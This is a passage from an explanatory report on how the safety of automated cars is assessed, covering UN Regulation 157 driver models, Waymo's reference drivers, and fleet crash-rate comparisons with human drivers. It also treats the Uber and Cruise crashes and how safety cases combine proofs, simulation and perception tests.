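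Pedestrians receive no training and may not realise that a car is automated. An experimenter can hide the driver inside a seat cover so that the car looks empty, then record whether people hesitate or step out. For dangerous encounters, researchers have to use virtual reality or a dummy, such as the one that Fremont and colleagues pulled across the road at GoMentum. Researchers can use a dummy to test the car's braking, but not to learn whether a pedestrian would choose to cross. A single session also can't show how pedestrians' behaviour will change as they get used to automated cars.

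### The human driver in UN Regulation 157

The second use of human-factors research is to set a standard for the automated car. *UN Regulation 157* does this for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive at Level 3 on motorways at up to 130 km/h. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls the regulation the first global one for approving automated driving systems. An annex divides dangerous situations into preventable and unpreventable ones by whether a simulated "competent and careful" driver would avoid a collision.

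The annex offers two such drivers, both of whom can only brake. UNECE, which publishes the regulation, specifies the first as follows for a cut-in:

1. The other car's centre moves more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, which is further than cars normally wander.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before braking starts.
4. The braking force builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s².

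The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below two seconds. If the other car holds its speed of 15 m/s, the driver at 25 m/s uses up the gap like this:

| Phase | Duration | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and delay | 1.15 s | 11.5 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.6 s | 5.5 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 1.0 s | 3.9 m |
| Total | about 2.8 s | about 21 m |

If the gap is only 20 metres when the other car leaves its normal path, the driver hits it at almost 4 m/s, so by this standard the collision is unpreventable. The automated car described earlier, which waited only half a second and then braked at a moderate 4 m/s², missed the other car by 2.5 metres. The regulation notes that automated systems may prevent some collisions that the model driver would not.

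The two driver models are guidance, and the regulation's main text contains a separate duty. If the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds:

closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

At a closing speed of 10 m/s, this is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The regulation measures the gap later in the manoeuvre, when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. If the car takes 0.8 seconds to get there after leaving its normal path, an initial gap of 20 metres has shrunk to 12. The system would then have to avoid a collision that the first model driver could not.

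### Why the worst-case distance is four times as long

The second model driver keeps a much larger gap, because this driver allows for the possibility that the car ahead will brake. With v and w as the speeds of the automated car and the other car, the safe distance is:

d = 0.75·v + v² / (2 × 4) − w² / (2 × 7) + 2

The driver reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes comfortably at 4 m/s², the other car brakes at up to 7 m/s², and 2 metres remain between them at the end. For the cut-in, these values give a distance of 18.8 + 78.1 − 16.1 + 2, or about 83 metres, close to the 87 metres from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

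Most of the difference between 21 and 83 metres comes from what the other car might do. The driver behind has to lose only 10 m/s if the other car continues at 15 m/s, but all 25 m/s if it stops, and braking distance rises with the square of the speed. The first model driver, braking as hard as before, would need about 61 metres if the other car braked at 7 m/s² from the start. The remaining 22 metres come mainly from the second driver's gentler braking.

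A gap of 21 metres is just enough to escape one particular cut-in, while at 83 metres a cautious driver could feel comfortable whatever happened next. If the gap is shorter than 83 metres, the second driver brakes harder as the danger grows, up to 6 m/s². After recognising the danger, this driver needs about 18 metres to avoid the slower car if it holds its speed. A cut-in at 20 metres would therefore be preventable under the second model but not under the first, although both are in the same annex.

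### Comparing the model drivers with real ones

In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes. These came from an American study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers for up to three years. In each case, a slower car changed lane abruptly and the driver behind braked in time.

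The team reconstructed the other car's path from video, removed the real driver's braking and let the simulated car continue at constant speed until one of the models braked. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a collision.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the real driver | 7 events | 28 events |
| Braked later | 27 events | 10 events |
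| Did not brake | 4 events | 0 events |
| Median difference from the real driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Collisions | 3 | 0 |

The first model reacts to the other car's position in its lane and always waits 1.15 seconds, however quickly that car is moving sideways. In all three collisions, the other car was changing lane fast. A real driver would probably notice the speed of the movement and respond sooner. The second model predicts the paths of both cars but doesn't account for how urgent the conflict is. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human driver, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away.

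The comparison somewhat favours the human drivers. By definition, the driver in a near-crash avoided the collision, so no model could have done better than the people in this sample. Olleja and colleagues also excluded distracted drivers and drivers who steered out of danger. Three collisions in 24 dangerous events are compatible with a true collision rate of about 3% to 32%. Even so, the first model's late braking is clear in most of the events, so that finding does not depend on the three collisions.

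Unrealistic driver models also appear outside the regulation. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) tested a published model on 3,279 lane changes by real motorway drivers. The researchers trained the model on each lane change, but when they put it in the same situation, it crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases.

### Waymo's attentive driver

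Waymo's first reference driver, NIEON, stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict, one who is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo (2026), a company post about NIEON's successor, describes the older model's main task as estimating when such a driver would react to a threat. The model treats the reaction as a response to surprise, so the delay can depend on how the situation develops.

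Waymo has used NIEON with reconstructions of real fatal crashes. Engineers rebuild the crash in a simulator, replace one of the people involved with the model driver and see whether the crash still happens. They then repeat the simulation with the automated system. Comparing the system with the original drivers would be too easy a test, since all of them crashed and some may have been drunk or distracted. The comparison with an attentive model driver shows whether the system offers more than sobriety and attention. The sample has the opposite bias to the near-crashes, because it leaves out every dangerous situation that somebody handled well.

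### A model that changes its mind

NIEON's successor, which Waymo calls ReD (Reference Driver), also decides how to escape and can revise that decision. Waymo developed the underlying model with Delft University of Technology, and Schumann and colleagues published it in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. They base it on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to bring about what they expect and prefer to observe. The model repeats the following steps:

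1. It estimates the other vehicle's distance and speed from its apparent size and how quickly that size grows. Growth below a threshold goes unnoticed.
2. It generates many possible paths for the other vehicle, with a preference for those that follow the rules of the road.
3. It measures how badly its current plan fits these futures and adds the result to a running total of surprise.
4. When the total reaches a threshold, it compares a limited number of new plans and chooses one. A good plan avoids a collision, keeps a safe margin, stays in lane, maintains speed and doesn't need harsh braking or steering.

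In one example, a driver travelling at 15 m/s is 1.5 seconds behind another car when it brakes hard. The modelled driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 seconds to move from one pedal to the other, for a total response time of 1.4 seconds. In a more urgent situation, surprise builds up faster, so the driver responds sooner. Olleja and colleagues found that both models in the regulation lack this sensitivity to urgency.

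Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters by hand to match human behaviour when a car ahead brakes and when an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane. They then tested the model on the Canadian junction experiment, in which a car turns right into the driver's path without giving way. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of people's. This is good evidence because the team did not change the model to fit the junction data, but each variant had only 26 human responses.

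The model also reproduces human failures. When an oncoming car headed straight at them, most volunteers in a British simulator collided with it, apparently because they couldn't tell which way it would go. The model collided in 82% of its runs, and in 52% when it could consider ten times as many plans. Without the gradual build-up of surprise, it avoided every collision in the harder junction variant, but it then reacted much faster than people do.

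A model can therefore drive better by matching human behaviour less accurately. Waymo presents ReD as a benchmark for a careful and competent driver, but the published experiments show that the model resembles ordinary volunteers, who were not selected for care or competence. The study also did not test the running example, a slower car cutting in on a motorway, so it doesn't show whether the model would match human drivers in that situation. Four of the study's seven authors work for Waymo, but the company has released the research code for non-commercial use, so other researchers can check the results.

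### Who counts as competent and careful

The disagreement is partly about whether the standard should describe real drivers or set an ideal. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) takes "careful" to mean recognising risks in time and "competent" to mean handling critical situations with great skill. On this reading, an average driver would not meet the standard. But the survey warns that a reference driver who is too careful would make automated cars too cautious to be of much use.

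Olleja and colleagues propose that, at a minimum, the model must avoid any crash that a competent and careful person would avoid. Otherwise, an authority could approve a system that is worse than a good human driver. An overcautious model would make the standard stricter than good human driving. Suppose another car drifts slightly, stays in its lane for two seconds and then cuts in sharply. A model that braked at the first drift would avoid the collision, so the authority would expect the automated car to avoid it too, although hardly any good driver would have braked so early. Such a standard would no longer represent a human driver, though some people might welcome its strictness.

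Avoiding collisions may also be too narrow a test of careful driving. A car that follows others too closely without hitting anything would pass a collision test, but few people would call it careful. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework that evaluates driving behaviour more broadly, both in test scenarios and after the car is in service.

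Associations of carmakers and suppliers also raised concerns about the proposed performance model, in a July 2021 paper listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157*. For the newer UN rules on automated driving systems, the drafters have avoided choosing a single model. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed wording that treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it and could use a reference driver, observed driving behaviour or a combination, with no approach presumed better than another. One manufacturer could then count the cut-in at 20 metres as unpreventable while another required its car to avoid it, and the approval authority would have to judge both explanations.

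## Crash records and failures of vehicles in service

A reference driver is only a model. Once a fleet has driven enough miles, analysts can compare it with the people who actually drive on the same streets. They divide the fleet's crashes by its miles, do the same for human drivers, and calculate the reduction:

reduction = 1 − (fleet crashes per mile / human crashes per mile)

Most of the difficulty lies in deciding which crashes and which miles to count.

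### Making the two rates comparable

In the United States, companies have to report their automated vehicles' crashes to NHTSA under its 2021 Standing General Order. Analysts take human crashes from police records and human mileage from government estimates. The company reports and police records define a crash differently. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) mentions an automated car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. The company reported it, but hardly any human driver would have called the police.

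NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of crashes with injuries to the police. Waymo therefore divides the human rate for such crashes by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Waymo makes no correction for airbag deployments, because nobody has estimated how many go unreported.

Another easy mistake is to compare an automated fleet's crashed vehicles per mile with human drivers' crashes per mile. When two human drivers hit each other, the police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, US drivers had 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. This comparison would therefore make a fleet as safe as those drivers look over 70% worse.

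Crash rates also depend on where vehicles drive. Suppose a fleet drives 50 million miles in a city where human drivers have 0.6 serious crashes per million miles in the centre and 0.2 in the suburbs. People drive a quarter of their miles in the centre, so their citywide average is 0.3. The fleet drives three-quarters of its miles in the centre, and human drivers with the same mix would average 0.5. The fair benchmark for the fleet is therefore 25 serious crashes, rather than the 15 that the citywide average would give.

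If the fleet has two serious crashes, the reduction is 1 − 2/25, or 92%. With so few crashes, chance could have greatly affected the count. A fleet that averages 7.2 crashes over this distance would have two or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and one that averages 0.24 would have two or more only 2.5% of the time. Dividing each average by 25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a 95% interval for the reduction of about 71% to 99%. This interval accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that the analyst chose the wrong benchmark.

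Waymo adjusts its benchmark for location in this way, but not for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. The fleet may drive more at night, in which case the benchmark is too strict, or it may be worse at driving in the dark. Nobody outside the company can tell which without mileage by hour.

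### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo's newest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area:

| Vehicles in crashes, per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone killed or seriously injured | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in the vehicle itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
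| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The first row amounts to about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The calculation used for the invented fleet gives an interval of roughly 85% to 99% for the reduction. The last row amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes, which Waymo (2026) converts into a number of people by assuming that each crash injures at least one person.

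The under-reporting correction affects the last row but doesn't decide it. Without the correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

The fleet does best at junctions, where it had 15 injury crashes compared with an expected 404. It does less well in front-to-rear crashes, which make up almost half of its injury crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169. Same-direction sideswipes are the other likely outcome of a cut-in, and the fleet had 12 that caused injuries compared with an expected 68.

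Waymo still leaves motorways out of the comparison because it has driven few miles on them. Even if motorway crashes were included, the published data would not give a crash rate per cut-in, because that also requires a count of the cut-ins that ended without a crash. That count can only come from the operator's own recordings.

Part of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo vehicles had nobody inside. Of those 31 crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% when the car was occupied. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash. It adds that airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether its car has passengers, fell by about as much as injuries did. The airbag evidence is persuasive for the overall result, although empty cars still lower the injury rate somewhat.

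Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers. Car age seems to explain little of the difference. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles found that Waymo's fleet had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021. The effect of distraction is harder to test because nobody knows how many miles people drive while attentive and sober.

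### The Insurance Institute's comparison

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, read the companies' descriptions of incidents. For each one, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. This way, they didn't have to estimate how many crashes people fail to report.

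The analysis began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. It excluded those that happened off public roads, involved a car under human control or were not really crashes, along with two that lacked a usable description. Of the remaining 736 incidents, it classified 80 as reportable and 79 as possibly reportable, and counted both groups.

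Waymo's result depends heavily on which incidents are counted. Its driverless cars had 372 incidents in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million, while human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million. On those raw counts, Waymo's rate is 83% higher than the human rate. Counting only Waymo's 64 reportable or possibly reportable crashes lowers its rate to 1.28 per million, which is 68% lower than the human rate, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

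The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement of which incidents were reportable. Human drivers would have had about 203 police-reported crashes over the same distance. For Waymo to have had as many, 139 of the 308 driverless incidents that the researchers dismissed would have to have been reportable. That is unlikely, since police involvement appears in the records for only 16% of all the incidents they dismissed. If they had counted only the definite cases, the reduction in crashes compared with human drivers would have been about 88%.

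Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that this study found roughly 65% fewer crashes "last year". That result isn't in the study, whose data end in 2024. The 65% is probably an approximation of the study's 68% reduction in police-reportable crashes of every severity. For crashes with injuries, the study found a reduction of 81%, close to Waymo's own 82%. It left out crashes in which the severity of any injury was unknown. If all of those had involved an injury, the reduction would be about 75%.

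IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, but that estimate is based on two crashes in about half a million miles, so the true rate could be anything from 87% below the human rate to almost four times as high.

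The choice of benchmark matters a great deal in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban region, including Oakland, although Waymo's cars drove mainly in the city itself. They put the human rate of injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles. Waymo's benchmark, which reflects the streets its cars use, is 6.71. It would still be about 4.6 without the correction for under-reporting, so the choice of streets affects the benchmark far more than unreported crashes do. Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to the risk its cars face, but it also makes the company look safer. Waymo still comes out ahead on the simpler benchmark, which supports its claim better than more precision in its own figures would.

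The institute's study also shows which vehicle struck the other in front-to-rear crashes between two vehicles. Driverless Waymos ran into the back of another vehicle twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, a rate 40% lower than for human-driven cars, but the interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher. The study therefore doesn't settle whether Waymo's cars brake in ways that other drivers don't expect.

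### Operators whose crash rate nobody can calculate

US companies must report crashes but not the miles their vehicles drive. Of the operators in the institute's study, only Waymo published enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 10 reportable or possibly reportable crashes, and Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, had 50. Either count could reflect good or bad driving, depending on how far the company's vehicles drove.

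Researchers can still compare the kinds of crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's incidents reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Cruise's higher share may mean that its crashes were worse or that it reported fewer minor ones. Among these crashes in driverless operation, they judged that the automated car was or might have been the main contributor in 9 of 41 for Cruise and 10 of 64 for Waymo. With so few crashes, this difference is too small to rank the two companies.

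Engadget reports that Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their introduction in Austin. The article gives no mileage and doesn't define an accident. As Waymo's raw counts show, mismatched definitions alone could produce this result. Tesla's record may well be worse, but the claim needs the same filtering that the institute applied to Waymo.

### Deaths, new software and new cities

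Deaths are still too few to compare. At the rate for human drivers in the institute's study, a fleet would be in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. If it had only two, the confidence interval would run from 0.24 to 7.2, which still includes six. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it counts them together with serious injuries. The combined figure is useful, but it can't rule out a fault that causes few crashes, most of them fatal.

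Waymo also combines all its software versions, because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each group. This can hide a bad update. Suppose a new version had five times the fleet's usual rate of serious crashes and drove 50 million miles, about what the fleet covers in three months. It would cause roughly three such crashes in that time, compared with the usual one every six months, yet the overall reduction would fall only from 95% to about 91%. Engineers who investigate each serious crash would notice the problem long before it became clear from the average.

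A fleet's record in one city is also limited evidence about its safety in another. According to Waymo (2026), its cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta by the end of March 2026 without a serious crash, while human drivers would have had 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 30% chance of doing as well. In Los Angeles, Waymo's cars also had no serious crashes by the end of June, but human drivers would have had about ten, and a fleet no safer than them would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching that record. Waymo lists a 100% reduction for both cities. Neither result shows how safe the cars are in snow, which hardly falls in any of the five cities.

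### Harm that a crash rate leaves out

Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its car, because police records also leave out vehicles that nobody hit. If a Waymo car brakes for no reason and two cars behind it collide only with each other, Waymo does not count the crash. This rule allows a fair comparison with human drivers, who cause such crashes too, but it excludes one of the main ways an overcautious car could do harm.

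Sudden braking can also hurt people without a collision. Engadget describes a September 2026 TechCrunch report, based on US workplace safety records, of dozens of injuries to people testing cars for Waymo and Zoox. They suffered sprains and whiplash, most often when a car braked sharply, in many cases for debris that wasn't there. These were test drives, so the injuries don't belong in a driverless crash rate, but they show that the false detections discussed earlier can injure people.

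Automated vehicles can also harm people outside the car without crashing. Streetsblog points out that crash statistics do not capture vehicles that block bike lanes or emergency crews, or that pass school buses. If a stationary car delays an ambulance, there is no crash report, even if the patient dies. In Wuhan, China, a malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road.

Teoh and colleagues note that more traffic could also offset a lower crash rate. With an 82% reduction, however, a fleet would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced before injury crashes increased.

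### Two crashes that ended programmes

When a car fails in service, investigators can trace what it detected and how it responded, which averages can't show. Teoh and colleagues name two crashes that damaged public confidence and led companies to shut down their programmes.

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then more than 100 metres away, travelling at about 19 m/s, and moderate braking at 4 m/s² would have stopped it in 46 metres. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her previous positions, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. When it finally detected an imminent collision,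 it suppressed braking for another second, a delay that engineers had added to avoid braking for false alarms.

To catch this fault in a perception test, the engineers needed to check whether the software kept track of the same person over several seconds, not only whether it reported an object. They could also have found it by simulating a pedestrian who crosses between junctions, but according to the NTSB the design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Engineers relying on a formal proof that assumed nobody would cross there would have approved the same software. The human operator, Uber's last safeguard, was looking away.

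In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but struck her and stopped. The car then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 6 metres. Its software had wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, and it was programmed to move out of traffic after such a collision. Cruise took all its driverless cars off the road, and NHTSA later reached a consent order with the company because it had not fully reported the crash.

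Pulling over is normally a sensible minimal risk manoeuvre. Here the software lacked a requirement that the car must not move while someone may be underneath it, and the sensors' view under the car was too poor to establish that someone was there. A typical simulated test ends at contact and records a failure, so it doesn't show what the car does next. A track test in which a dummy ends up under the bumper could have shown this. Model checking could have covered every sequence of events after a collision, as it did for Selvaraj's lane-change software, but only if someone had first written down the missing requirement.

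The crash also shows a weakness of the federal records. Researchers who calculate crash rates depend on what companies report, and in this case the company left the most important part of the crash out of its report.

### Floods, smoke, school buses and emergency crews

Most failures publicly reported in 2026 were not ordinary collisions. Engadget describes several, mostly without explaining what went wrong in the software, so the causes below are possibilities.

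Waymo issued a recall after several of its cars drove into flooded streets. The perception software may have mistaken deep water for a wet road, or it may have detected the water but the planner had no rule against entering it. A developer could tell which happened by replaying the recordings and checking whether the water appeared in the software's description of the scene. Labelled recordings of flooded roads would test for the first fault before release, and simulated floods would test for the second. A developer that excluded flooded roads from the operational design domain would still need the first test.

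Zoox recalled over a hundred vehicles in July because they failed to identify smoke, after one drove into an active emergency scene. This points more clearly to a perception failure, since smoke, like heavy spray, can impair both camera and lidar at once. Perception tests with separate results for smoke would have revealed the weakness, but only if smoke was among the conditions tested.

Waymo's cars also broke the rules on passing school buses. This should have been among the easiest failures to prevent, because the law states what a driver must do, the bus displays flashing lights, and an engineer can write the rule in temporal logic and test it on a track. If the cars recognised the signal and passed anyway, their rule was wrong or incomplete. If they didn't recognise it, for instance because another vehicle hid part of the bus, the right check would have been a perception test with partly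 hidden buses. The NTSB is separately investigating a crash in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone and caused minor injuries. That crash does count in the statistics, but one minor injury barely changes them.

Emergency crews present a harder problem. In July, according to Streetsblog, NHTSA warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders, and it later said it was speeding up work on federal performance standards. An officer may wave traffic through a red light, or a firefighter may need a car to reverse away from a hose. The car then has to recognise who has authority and which ordinary rule to suspend. Engineers can simulate such scenes only after they learn what responders actually do, so some of the missing evidence must come from human-factors experiments in which police officers and firefighters try to direct an empty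 car.

### Missing requirements and perception errors

Across these cases, missing or incomplete requirements look like the most common cause. Uber's design did not account for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, Cruise's did not account for a person under the car, and the trouble with emergency crews probably has a similar cause. Perception errors come second, having contributed to both of the earlier crashes, and they seem to be the main fault in the Zoox recall. The failures involving flooded streets and school buses could have either cause.

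None of these accounts lists a mistaken proof as a cause. That is weak evidence in favour of proofs, since none mentions that a company had proved anything about the behaviour that failed. Simulation's role is harder to judge, because outsiders don't know which scenarios the companies ran before release. But engineers who leave a situation out of the requirements will usually leave it out of the simulator too.

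Recalls and investigations also over-represent conspicuous faults. A car in a flooded street attracts witnesses and cameras, whereas one that predicts a cut-in badly and brakes half a second late appears in the records as an ordinary crash. Teoh and colleagues thought a driverless Waymo was or might have been the main contributor in 10 police-reportable crashes. Companies had redacted part or all of nearly every incident description the team read, so an outsider can seldom tell whether perception, prediction or planning was at fault.

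## Combining the evidence in a safety case

No single kind of evidence covers every step from the first camera image to the car stopping in time, so engineers have to combine several in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case for SMIRK, the pedestrian braking system, covers a single neural network in a simulator, but one for an automated driving system has to cover the whole car and the company that operates it.

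### The parts of a safety case

For the cut-in, one branch of a safety case might look like this:

- Claim: on dry motorways in daylight, the car collides in no more than 1 in 10,000 cut-ins at gaps of 20 metres or more.
- Argument: the planner brakes in time whenever perception is accurate enough, and perception is almost always accurate enough.
- Evidence: a proof about the planner, and perception results from recorded cut-ins.
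- Assumptions: the tyres grip as well as the proof requires, and the other driver doesn't brake hard after pulling in.
- Doubts: the recordings come from only two cities, and the people who labelled them may have overlooked some cars.

The developer starts with a broad claim, such as "the car is acceptably safe on motorways", and splits it into narrower ones until each can be tested or proved. The developer also has to explain why the narrower claims together are enough to support the broad one. If the split leaves out a hazard, all the narrower claims can be true while the broad one is false. For example, Cruise could have had excellent evidence about braking and pulling over but none that covered a person under the car.

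A doubt may concern the evidence (some labels are wrong), the step from evidence to claim (drivers elsewhere cut in more sharply) or the claim itself (a car in service has crashed). The developer can respond by collecting more evidence, restricting where the car drives, or accepting the doubt as part of the residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures.

A written safety case lets other people find mistakes. SMIRK's team published both its requirements and its tests, so readers can see that the limit on repeated misses differs between the two, which the test results alone would not have shown.

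### Five kinds of evidence compared

| Evidence | What engineers examine | What a good result guarantees or supports | What it assumes | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | A mathematical model of the planner or network | The stated property, for every input in the defined set | The model matches the car, and other drivers stay within the stated limits | A counterexample, or measurements that contradict the model |
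| Simulation | The driving software in artificial traffic | A crash rate for that artificial traffic | Realistic sensors, vehicles and drivers, in realistic proportions | Track runs that fail where the simulation passed |
| Perception test | The software's object lists from labelled recordings | An upper limit on the error rate in similar conditions | Correct labels, and independent recordings that resemble future traffic | More frequent errors in new recordings |
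| Human experiment | Volunteers in a simulator or test car | A range of responses for people like the volunteers | People behave the same way in daily use | Slower or different responses in service |
| Fleet record | Crashes and miles on public roads | A crash rate for past software on past roads | Complete reports, a fair benchmark and no important change since | A higher crash rate in later miles |

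Strong evidence of one kind can't make up for weak evidence of another, because each kind depends on assumptions that engineers have to check with another kind.

### A perfect proof and 30,000 cut-ins

Suppose a developer has proved that the planner avoids a collision in every cut-in with a gap of at least 20 metres and a closing speed of at most 10 m/s. The proof assumes that the other driver holds a constant speed, and that the perception system reports the other car early enough for braking to begin within half a second and places it within a metre of its true position. Engineers then test the perception system on 30,000 independent recorded cut-ins and find that it meets both requirements every time.

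If p is the probability of a breach in one cut-in, the rule of three gives the largest value compatible with this result at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3 / 30,000 = 1 / 10,000

As long as the proof's other assumptions hold, a collision can happen only after a breach:

probability of a collision ≤ probability of a breach ≤ 1 / 10,000

The combined claim is therefore no stronger than 1 breach in 10,000 cut-ins, even though the proof has no exceptions. If a fleet meets a million such cut-ins a year, this evidence can't rule out 100 breaches.

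A simulated crash rate of 1 in a million doesn't improve the figure. The simulation requires an input for how often perception breaches its limits, and the developer has never recorded a breach. The simulated crash rate therefore depends on an assumed breach rate, which is the quantity in question.

The car may well be much better than the evidence shows. A car with a true breach rate of 1 in a million would get through 30,000 cut-ins without a breach 97% of the time. But a car with a rate of 1 in 20,000 would also do so 22% of the time, so passing the test doesn't reliably distinguish between them.

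The proof is still useful because the developer would otherwise have to test perception and planning together, and repeat the test whenever either changed. Because the proof covers planning, a change to the planner requires only a new proof, and the developer can put all the testing effort into perception.

The proof's other assumptions need numbers too:

probability of a collision ≤ P(perception breach) + P(other driver brakes) + P(own brakes are weaker than assumed)

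If 1 in 1,000 drivers brakes hard straight after cutting in, the limit rises to at least about 1 in 900, and further perception tests would make little difference. At a gap of 20 metres, even a better planner can't prevent these collisions, so they belong in the safety case as residual risk.

The cut-ins must also be independent. Suppose the engineers recorded the 30,000 cut-ins on 3,000 drives, ten on each, and that perception handles either all ten or none, depending on the weather that day. The recordings are then equivalent to only 3,000 independent cases, which support a failure-rate bound of only 1 in 1,000.

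### Ways to strengthen the claim

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, assess ten ways to reduce the road testing that such a claim requires. They start from an example in ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a fault. An automatic emergency brake might brake for nothing and cause a car behind to hit it. The developer takes the rate at which human drivers have rear-end collisions, requires the brake to act needlessly no more often than that, and calculates the test distance:

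distance = −ln(α) / A

Here A is the highest acceptable rate, and α is the accepted chance of passing a system that exceeds it. With α = 0.05, this is the rule of three again, so for a rate of one rear-end collision per million kilometres, the test car must drive 3 million kilometres without braking needlessly. If it brakes needlessly even once, it fails. The developer may not make up for the failure by driving further, because extra chances to pass would make a bad system more likely to get through.

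Several of the ten approaches could strengthen the claim about the cut-in. These are the figures they would give, starting from the 30,000 clean recordings:

| Step | Limit it could support | Main extra assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Record 3 million cut-ins without a breach | 1 in a million | The software stays the same throughout |
| Stage 370 breaches, none of which ends in a collision | About 1 in 800,000 | Staged breaches resemble real ones |
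| Add 30,000 older recordings in which the camera was late but radar compensated | About 1 in 700,000 | The older recordings resemble what the new system will meet |
| Add a second perception channel with an equally clean record | 1 in 100 million | The channels' breaches are independent |
| Accept 50% confidence instead of 95% | 1 in 43,000 | An even chance of passing a system at the limit is acceptable |

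Not every breach leads to a collision, so in the second row the developer multiplies the limit on breaches by the limit on collisions per breach. Both limits are statistical estimates, so each needs 97.5% confidence for their product to have 95%. However, the recordings contain no breaches, so nobody knows what a real one looks like. Engineers might stage short delays on a track, only for the real breaches to be cars that perception never reports.

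The third row is based on a more frequent event that must come before a breach. Suppose a breach is possible only if the camera detects the other car late, which happened in 300 of the 30,000 cut-ins, and that radar compensated every time. Those 300 successes show only that radar fails in at most about 1% of such cases. Since the camera is late in 1% of cut-ins, multiplying the two gives an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 again, no better than before. Betschinske and colleagues describe the same problem with false alarms in emergency braking. One possible solution they describe is to add cases from the recordings of earlier systems. The developer then has to show that the old and new cases are alike, and they consider how to do this an open question.

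The fourth row shows the largest gain but has the weakest basis. In the city recordings discussed earlier, the lowest correlation between camera and lidar misses was 0.16. If breaches were correlated that strongly, two channels would support a claim of only about 1 in 62,000. The developer also can't measure the correlation between breaches from recordings that contain no breaches.

Engineers could also make the planner more tolerant of delays in detection. If it braked at 6 m/s² instead of 4, it could still avoid the collision after a one-second delay. Breaches of this looser limit should be rarer, but 30,000 recordings without one still support an upper bound of only 1 in 10,000 on the breach rate, because zero breaches gives the same bound under either limit. To show that the rate is lower, engineers would have to measure how close each recording came to the limit and extrapolate to longer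 delays, which is called extreme value analysis. This works if long delays follow the same pattern as short ones, which may not be true when spray hides a car.

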